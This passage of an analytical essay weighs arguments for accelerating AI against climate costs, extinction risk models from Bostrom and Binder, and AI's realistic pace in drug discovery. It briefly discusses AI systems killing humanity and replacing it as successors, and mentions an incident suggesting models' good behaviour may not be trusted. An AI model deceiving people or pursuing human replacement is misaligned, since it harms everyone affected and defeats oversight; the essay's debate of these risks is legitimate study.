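If data centres emit 350 million tonnes, AI has to deliver 25% of its potential savings, after rebound, to offset those emissions. If they emit 500 million tonnes, it has to deliver 36%. The calculation is slightly biased against AI because it includes emissions from data centres that do no AI work. But even the best result in the table would cut today's emissions by only about 3%.

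The variable *r* stands for the rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. In the IEA's example, self-driving cars could use over 20% less fuel than ordinary cars, but a 20% saving disappears if people travel 25% further. Some passengers would also switch from trains and buses. AI can also make it cheaper to extract oil. The IEA calculates that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars, though it doesn't predict that AI will cause such a fall. The agency modelled low and high rebound effects but declined to estimate an upper limit.

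Economic growth could also cancel out the energy that AI saves. The IEA estimates that growth driven by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, while proven uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. How much the extra demand adds to emissions depends on how clean the energy is. Anyone who defends speed because it brings growth has to include this demand when arguing that speed helps the climate.

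### How good is the evidence for the savings?

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), Ketan Joshi, an analyst who has worked in renewable energy, reviewed the evidence for 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the Stern study, four Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report. For each claim, Joshi recorded the kind of AI involved and the best evidence cited.

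Only 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper, and 36% cited nothing. Another 29% cited company websites or reports, and the rest relied on sources such as news articles or unpublished papers. The IEA's claim that AI can prevent up to half of building material waste came from the website of a company that sells construction estimates.

Some claims also credit AI with emissions cuts that would have happened without it. Google wrote that its tool for mapping sunny roofs would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. Joshi found that this figure includes all the emissions the solar panels would avoid, even though people might have installed many of the panels without the tool.

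Google has also often claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, including in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Stern and colleagues criticise the estimate too, because it came from companies that sell AI and didn't fully disclose their methods. But the data behind the Stern study aren't openly available either. Systemiq, a consultancy that employs several of the study's co-authors, holds them.

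Of the 154 claims, 150 were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast the wind or spot objects in satellite images. The other four, all from one Microsoft document, were about consumer chatbots and similar tools. Joshi found no large, verified cut in emissions from a consumer tool such as ChatGPT.

Joshi discloses in *NEW REPORT* that several environmental campaign groups supported the review, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth US. The review's method is also limited, because a claim can be true without a citation and counting claims doesn't measure how many tonnes of emissions each application saves. Joshi didn't examine the models behind the IEA and Stern totals, and misreports one of the Stern results as a 36% cut in emissions. The 36% is the share of the gap between current pledges and a more ambitious path that AI would close. So the review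 gives good reason to distrust the large totals, but it doesn't show that AI's net effect on the climate is harmful.

### Does the climate need a better frontier model?

David Rolnick, a researcher who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, makes an objection that applies even if the savings are real. Joshi quotes him complaining that power-hungry systems such as ChatGPT are mostly not the ones that cut emissions, and that people could have the systems that do without the power-hungry ones. For example, a program that predicts tomorrow's wind doesn't need to be able to write text or code. Governments could pay for more such programs without speeding up work on the next general model, which would be an example of differential technological development.

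The modest argument gives little reason for acceleration, because the IEA calculated its savings from applications that already exist. Faster adoption would deliver those savings even if frontier progress stopped, so *m*, the share of the benefit that depends on the frontier, is close to zero here.

Frontier AI has a bigger role in inventing new technologies. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. Specialised AI has already helped with early research. DeepMind's GNoME program identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells, but chemists still have to make the materials and test them.

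General models may do more of this work in future, such as helping to design a better battery or a fusion reactor. Joshi's sources date from 2025 or earlier, and the IEA notes that AI's capabilities are improving quickly. In *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, the IEA also expects AI to speed up innovation in batteries and solar power. Investors have shown little interest so far. Only 2% of the money that energy start-ups have raised went to companies focused on AI, according to RiEnergia.

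If an AI designed a working fusion reactor in 2028, people would still have to license it, raise the money, train the builders and connect it to a grid. Semafor reports that queues of projects waiting for a grid connection are already at record levels. Finance can be just as scarce. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023, according to Stern and colleagues.

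Much of the technology for cutting emissions is already good enough to install. Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, writes in the foreword to its *World Energy Outlook* (2025) that ways to cut emissions substantially are well understood and often cost-effective. Solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026 Key findings* (2026). AI could shorten some of the remaining delays by helping engineers plan grids or officials process permits, but today's models can already do much of that paperwork.

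Without public policy, companies may also have weaker commercial incentives to use AI for the climate than to use it to influence what consumers buy, according to a statement that Systemiq published with the Stern study. Faster AI development would give companies better tools for both purposes but wouldn't change which is more profitable.

### Schmidt's bet

Schmidt was right that the world will miss its most ambitious climate target. Every scenario in the 2025 *World Energy Outlook* exceeds 1.5°C of warming at some point, even with very rapid emissions cuts, but the world can still avoid the worst outcomes by reaching net zero by mid-century, according to a summary by IISD, a think tank. Governments' policies in late 2024 would have led to about 2.4°C of warming by 2100, according to the IEA, and every tenth of a degree below that prevents some harm.

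Waiting for a breakthrough does harm because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C of warming, whenever people emit it. The next table starts with emissions of 35 billion tonnes a year, roughly today's level. The other assumptions are invented: steady cuts lower annual emissions by 1 billion tonnes each year until they reach zero, and a breakthrough in clean energy doubles that rate.

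| What happens | Total future emissions, billion tonnes | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|
| Steady cuts start now, no breakthrough | 613 | 0.28°C |
| No cuts for ten years, then a breakthrough | 656 | 0.30°C |
| No cuts for ten years, then steady cuts without a breakthrough | 963 | 0.43°C |
| Steady cuts start now, breakthrough after ten years | 456 | 0.21°C |

In this example, waiting ten years for a breakthrough is slightly worse than making steady cuts and never getting one. But the world can pursue both, and the breakthrough still prevents 156 billion tonnes of emissions if the cuts start now.

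Schmidt could reply that betting on AI doesn't mean abandoning other climate policies. The bet would then directly add only the emissions from data centres, which are much smaller than Schmidt implied when he predicted that AI's needs would swamp other efforts to save energy, as quoted in Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*. At 500 million tonnes a year, those emissions would total 5 billion tonnes over ten years. If the breakthrough would prevent 156 billion tonnes, the bet lowers expected emissions as long as it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points. On emissions alone, it is a better gamble than its critics tend to allow. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, but that doesn't change the calculation.

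Schmidt's bet on AI assumes that people will miss the climate targets because they aren't organised to meet them, but a new invention may run into the same problem. A cheap enough technology can partly get around this, since people install solar panels to save money even where climate policy is weak. The breakthrough would therefore have to be cheap, and it would still need wires and permits. Schmidt's choice between betting on AI and constraining it also leaves out the option of letting companies build data centres but requiring them to use clean power.

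Moreover, acceleration only makes a breakthrough come sooner. In the last case in the table, a breakthrough after nine years instead of ten would prevent about 13 billion more tonnes of emissions and 0.006°C of warming. Assuming each tonne causes $200 of damage, the earlier breakthrough would be worth about $2.5 trillion, or roughly 2% of annual world output.

That is a lot of money, but it justifies very little added risk of extinction. In Charles Jones's work on growth and risk, a year of an American's life is worth about six years of consumption. If the same ratio holds worldwide and a catastrophe would shorten each person's life by 40 years, the loss per person would equal 240 years of consumption. The largest added risk worth accepting for the earlier breakthrough is then about 0.02 ÷ 240, or roughly one in 12,000. If only half of the year saved depends on frontier progress, the limit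 falls to about one in 24,000.

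## Do deaths from disease and ageing justify accepting the risk?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from age-related and other medical causes. Curing ageing a year sooner could prevent tens of millions of deaths, so it might do far more good than speeding up a clean-energy breakthrough. Whether AI could soon prevent many of these deaths is a factual question, separate from the moral question of how much danger people should accept if it could. This section is about the moral question, so the arguments here assume that advanced AI would greatly lengthen life.

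### Whose lives count?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a well-known case on each side. His essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) compared the value of faster technological progress with that of a lower risk of extinction. As Barnett (2026) summarises the argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, faster progress might save billions of lives, but a civilisation that spread through space could eventually support far more than 10²³ people. On this argument, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving everyone alive today.

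On this reasoning, the length of a delay hardly matters. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years, waiting ten years would give up one part in 100 million of its future, so the wait would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

This conclusion depends on an impersonal view, in which future people matter even when our choices determine whether they exist. In a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that this view favours speed, because people alive now benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

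Bostrom (2026) worked out that second case in detail 23 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today is going to die anyway. A patient who refuses the operation may live a few more months, while one who accepts may die on the table or gain many healthy years. The paper adopts the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

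### The simplest model

Bostrom assumes that if nobody builds superintelligence, people alive today will live another 40 years on average. He assumes that if someone builds it and it fails, everyone will die at once, and that if it succeeds, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

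Let *x* be the probability of failure. Launching gives people 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*, so it raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. Rearranging gives

**x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%**

The break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

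Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. He told one reader that describing the result that way could be highly misleading, because the model shows only when life expectancy rises and ignores many other things that matter. However, the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the misreading easy.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch, instead of only between now and never. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but some people die while they wait. Let *p* be the current risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

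**p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the right-hand side comes to 18.6%. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. A year's research then removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk. The deaths during that year cost slightly less, about 1.9 points, so a short wait is worthwhile. Bostrom's table gives the best waiting times for other cases, including these:

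| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

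The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and research is neither very slow nor very fast. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In it, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right life expectancy but far too many deaths in the first years, because most people alive today are not yet old. Each year 62 million people die, about 0.8% of the world's population. At that death rate, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, instead of 18.6%. That threshold would rise slowly as today's population aged.

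### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People may care less about benefits in the distant future, so he discounts future benefits by 3% a year. Life after superintelligence may also be better, so he measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which give more weight to better years of life. He also allows for the possibility that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. For example, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

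The table adds these refinements one at a time. The break-even risks follow from Bostrom's formulas. The two waiting times come from his tables and assume that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk below which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
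| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the break-even risk, because nearly all the benefit in the simplest model lies centuries away. A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. It also makes surviving to enjoy that life more important, and waiting still improves the odds. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%.

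Even in the most cautious version in the table, if the risk starts at 50%, people wait more than eight years and then still launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work.

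In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% over the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If AGI with a 20% risk existed today, the risk would fall to 13.9% after the first period and 10.5% a year later, but only to 8.1% after another five years. The best pause in the model is therefore 1.3 years.

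If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model would be to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, instead of taking five years to build it and pausing for about nine months. They would launch it four and a half years sooner, with a risk of 10.5% instead of 9.4%. If the risk started at 80%, however, the best plan would be to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

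The case for hurrying towards AGI depends on the assumption that hurrying adds no danger of its own. If racing makes developers more secretive or less careful, AGI that arrives sooner may also start out riskier. The plan also requires a developer far enough ahead to pause at the end. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using its lead to work on safety, but a lead of a few months would be too short for a pause of 1.3 years. If competition prevented the pause in this example, developers would launch AGI at a risk of 20%, nearly twice as high as planned.

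Testing could help decide how long the pause should last. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and a system with a 20% risk fails each safety test 20% of the time. In the five-year scenario, acting on the test results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause by two years, because people no longer wait when the results are good. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

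Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or exempt the armed forces and push AI work into secret military projects. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously abrupt when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He thinks an international ban is especially likely to last too long, because no developer would be left to continue the work. These dangers apply much more to a global ban than to a few extra months of testing by one company.

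### The old and the young

The best time to launch depends on how likely a person is to die while waiting. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year gains about 2 percentage points of safety by waiting but loses about 8 points from the risk of dying first, so they should want to launch immediately. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year, though they would lose more by waiting when they are older.

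People who are sick or poor may also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Many philosophers think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since poor people also tend to die sooner.

It is less clear whether old people count as worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already lived longer. Bostrom asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which in rich countries tends to favour older people, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

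Others might say that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", extra centuries are worth little and an early launch mainly endangers the young, so the best time to launch is much later. Bostrom replies that old age looks unattractive because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much danger they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

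### What people want besides a long life

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where readers objected that people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but noted that concern for ageing parents favours speed. He thinks the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis.

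Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the wait before launch. In Bostrom's second model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 18.6%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait about 19.6 years and launch at a risk of 6.3%.

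Someone who takes the impersonal view would wait longer still. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the danger that another disaster ends civilisation first. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and research again cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, this would take 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's second model. The wait is so much longer because a civilisation is far less likely to end in a given year than an individual is to die.

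Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, which can happen if safety research is slow or other disasters are likely. Binder also warns that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even larger risks.

Another LessWrong reader applied Bostrom's reasoning to earlier generations. Under the simplest model, people in the past with 40 years left to live should have accepted a 4% chance of living 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction. Had they accepted, they would probably have died, and nobody alive today would exist. A strict person-affecting view doesn't count the absence of today's people as a loss, which many people would consider a good reason to reject the view.

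Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He gives it some weight alongside other ethical theories, an approach known as a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth knowing what each theory implies. He has also replied to critics that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live in later ages.

### Who agreed to the operation?

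In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

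A LessWrong reader made a similar objection to the surgery analogy, and Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want somebody to work out the odds. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a surgeon operates only on patients who agree, whereas a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who refused. Bostrom expects processes that are not fully legitimate to decide the outcome anyway, and asks how people can make small improvements to it. His expectation may be realistic, but it doesn't give the people who bear the risk a reason to accept it.

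People who are dying could object that nobody asked them about a delay either. A worldwide vote would give them a say, though the majority could still outvote them. Many people also think that exposing someone to a new danger needs stronger justification than failing to rescue them from an existing one.

Bostrom's simplest model, like Jones's, treats a risk of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. For example, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than 10% of people dying for certain. One reader pointed out that, by that logic, killing 96% of people would be justified if it let the rest live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would produce much more unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable,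 but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here, the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom does write that his analysis implies no particular policy. But the abstract omits that disclaimer, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution gave its readers only the abstract in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom admitted on LessWrong that people might well quote the paper carelessly, and said he had no special talent for staying "on message".

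### Would AI successors make up for our extinction?

Barnett rejects the argument from future generations more directly. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave nobody to settle the universe, but AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilisation of their own. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive but would not necessarily prevent the 10²³ future lives that Bostrom's 2003 argument relies on.

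On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett published the essay, critics of delay also argue that the usual case for it appears utilitarian but isn't. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, so if AI systems were conscious and lived well, their lives would count as much as human ones. The critics conclude that anyone who would still consider human extinction an astronomical loss must value the human species for its own sake. They compare replacement by AI to the way each human generation dies and gives way to the next.

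One answer is to accept the charge. People are allowed to care about human relationships and culture without being utilitarians, and many do. Children also inherit much of their parents' culture and values, and they don't normally kill their parents to replace them.

A utilitarian can also favour caution because nobody knows what the successors would be like, and they might not be conscious. Barnett thinks this worry wrongly gives biological brains a special status, but a reader pointed out that machine minds could be far stranger than ours, perhaps with only fleeting moments of experience. Another reader noted that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could maintain their own power stations, which would leave no successors.

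A third reader, Denkenberger, argued that a human future and an AI future are extremely unlikely to be exactly equal in value. With so many future lives at stake, even a tiny difference in value would outweigh the interests of everyone alive. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control, so the difference might last only briefly by cosmic standards. Denkenberger answered that even a 1% chance of keeping control permanently would leave astronomical stakes. This answer works if delay has some chance of permanently improving the distant future, but it doesn't establish whether humans or machines would make better use of that future.

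### What would a delay achieve?

Barnett thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only one point. A simple count of lives puts the break-even point between these cases. If superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.8% of the world's population, so it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of those deaths, the threshold would be 0.4 points.

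Barnett considers the risk very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Another reader pointed out that if society learns by living with a technology, faster progress leaves it less time to learn.

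In January 2026 Barnett also saw no evidence that AI models' good behaviour was a deception. The Hugging Face incident that summer weakens the case for trusting models' ordinary behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they deceive people as part of a long-term plan.

Barnett's stronger argument about the benefits is that most scenarios in which AI kills everyone require it to be extraordinarily capable, and an AI that capable could also do a great deal for medicine. It is inconsistent to assume that superintelligence could invent deadly nanotechnology but could not help to cure diseases. But the two outcomes need not be equally likely. Curing ageing requires an AI to pursue a specific goal that people have chosen, while it might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing any of many other goals.

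### Other routes to a longer life

The surgery analogy depends on the patient having no other treatment. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people would lose less by waiting for a safer launch. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. People would then decline less over a 50-year wait than they now do in ten years.

He also calculates what would happen if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI existed but before anyone deployed it widely. If AGI with a 50% risk existed today and safety research progressed as in the five-year scenario, the lower death rate would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. If near-AGI systems instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause would generally be shorter. With an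 initial risk of 20%, it would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

Critics on LessWrong complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is. In his main tables, he assumes that the death rate stays the same until launch, which leaves out the possibility that a 30-year-old could wait decades and still benefit. Readers also suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that almost nobody signs up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly.

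Specialised AI might speed up that medicine without the dangers of a general superintelligence. A reader of Barnett's essay proposed advancing biological tools such as AlphaFold while slowing the development of language models. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for health, because new treatments also depend on manufacturing and distribution. He added that the abilities that make such agents useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, specialised tools would bring only part of the benefit, but they could still save some of the people who would otherwise die during a delay.

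## How soon could faster AI lengthen lives?

Before a treatment can cut death rates, researchers have to discover it, test it on patients and get it approved, and patients have to be able to obtain it. AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others. Bostrom's model instead assumes that superintelligence would cut death rates as soon as people launched it.

### What Amodei and Hassabis predicted

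The best-known optimistic forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that "powerful AI" would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei uses the term for millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. The 5 to 10 years begin only when such a system exists. He expected this progress to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150.

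Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, that are made about once a year. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could make these discoveries come ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

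He was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and biological data are often poor.

Hassabis told the interviewer Scott Pelley that "there's a good chance we could cure many diseases, or prevent them entirely", perhaps within a decade, according to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind. Hvylya reports that he expects its full drug-design system to take five to ten years and considers clinical trials and regulation the harder problem. He first promised human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

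*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to explain Amodei's timescale. If AI can do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)**

If 90% of research is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if the routine work took no time at all. A century of progress would then take at least ten years. If AI made the routine work ten times as fast, which the paper describes as plausible, the overall speed-up would be only 5.3, and a century of progress would take 19 years. Both estimates depend on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured.

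### What AI has done for medicine so far

The most impressive results come from simulations. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The study doesn't measure whether patients live longer, but a better diagnosis can save a life if a treatment exists, so the results are a good reason to test such systems in hospitals.

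Other companies simulate drug trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT shared predictions for several trials before their results were known, and has been right about five out of six. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would disappoint, but wrongly expected Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen to succeed. Guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is promising but far too short to justify replacing any real trials.

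In the laboratory, AI has found molecules that might become treatments. Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, helped Stanford researchers identify the cancer drug vorinostat as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis. In miniature livers grown from cells, the drug reduced one disease-related change by 91%, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude ran a project to design small proteins that stick to chosen targets, and 354 of 1,320 designs stuck. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* points out that the tests measured only binding. A protein can bind to its target and still do nothing useful in the body, or be poisonous.

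Evidence from patients is much more limited. Raminderpal Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) describes the first mid-stage trial of a drug for which AI chose the biological target and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses, as researchers would expect if the drug works, but the trial had only 71 participants.

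Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. Even that ruling might not be strong evidence about AI's ability to discover drugs, because zasocitinib's discoverers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

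### How much time would faster discovery save?

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Once researchers have a promising molecule and have tested it in the laboratory and on animals, it goes through three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's figures:

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
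| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column suggests that only 6 or 7% of drugs get through all three phases. KSL gives an approval rate of about 12%, which has changed little in decades. The two figures probably cover different sets of drugs, but by either measure the great majority fail.

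Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, one year of laboratory and animal tests, six years of human trials and one year of review. These figures are invented, but their total of 12 years is realistic. If AI halves the discovery time, the total falls by 17%, to 10 years. Even if discovery took no time, the total would still be eight years. In the best case so far, AI has roughly halved discovery time. The lung drug took 18 months to get from a target to a candidate ready for safety testing, while traditional methods would have needed three to four years.

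AI could save more time by choosing better drugs to test. For example, suppose companies start testing one new candidate for a disease each year. If 70% pass phase 1, 29% of those pass phase 2 and 30% of those pass phase 3, the first success would be about the 16th candidate, on average. The table shows how much sooner patients would get a treatment if each factor changed on its own.

| What changes | Successes per 100 candidates | Average number of candidates needed | Treatment arrives sooner by |
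|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 | 16.4 | – |
| Discovery takes two years instead of four | 6.1 | 16.4 | 2 years |
| 45% pass phase 2 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 years |
| 45% pass phase 2 and 45% pass phase 3 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 years |
| Companies test two candidates a year | 6.1 | 16.4 | 8.2 years |

At biotech companies built around AI, 45% of drugs advance from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. These phase 2 figures are real, but the 45% figure for phase 3 is invented. The phase 2 data are also limited, and a company can raise its rate by sending weaker drugs into phase 3, where more of them will fail. Bilodeau likewise notes that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later.

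Testing two drug candidates a year helps almost as much as choosing better ones does in the best case, but it needs twice as many trials. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human testing. KSL reports that, according to the consulting firm McKinsey, spending on AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025 and went mainly to areas such as designing molecules, where the technology works best, and less to the industry's main bottlenecks.

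### Are scientists running out of tests or ideas?

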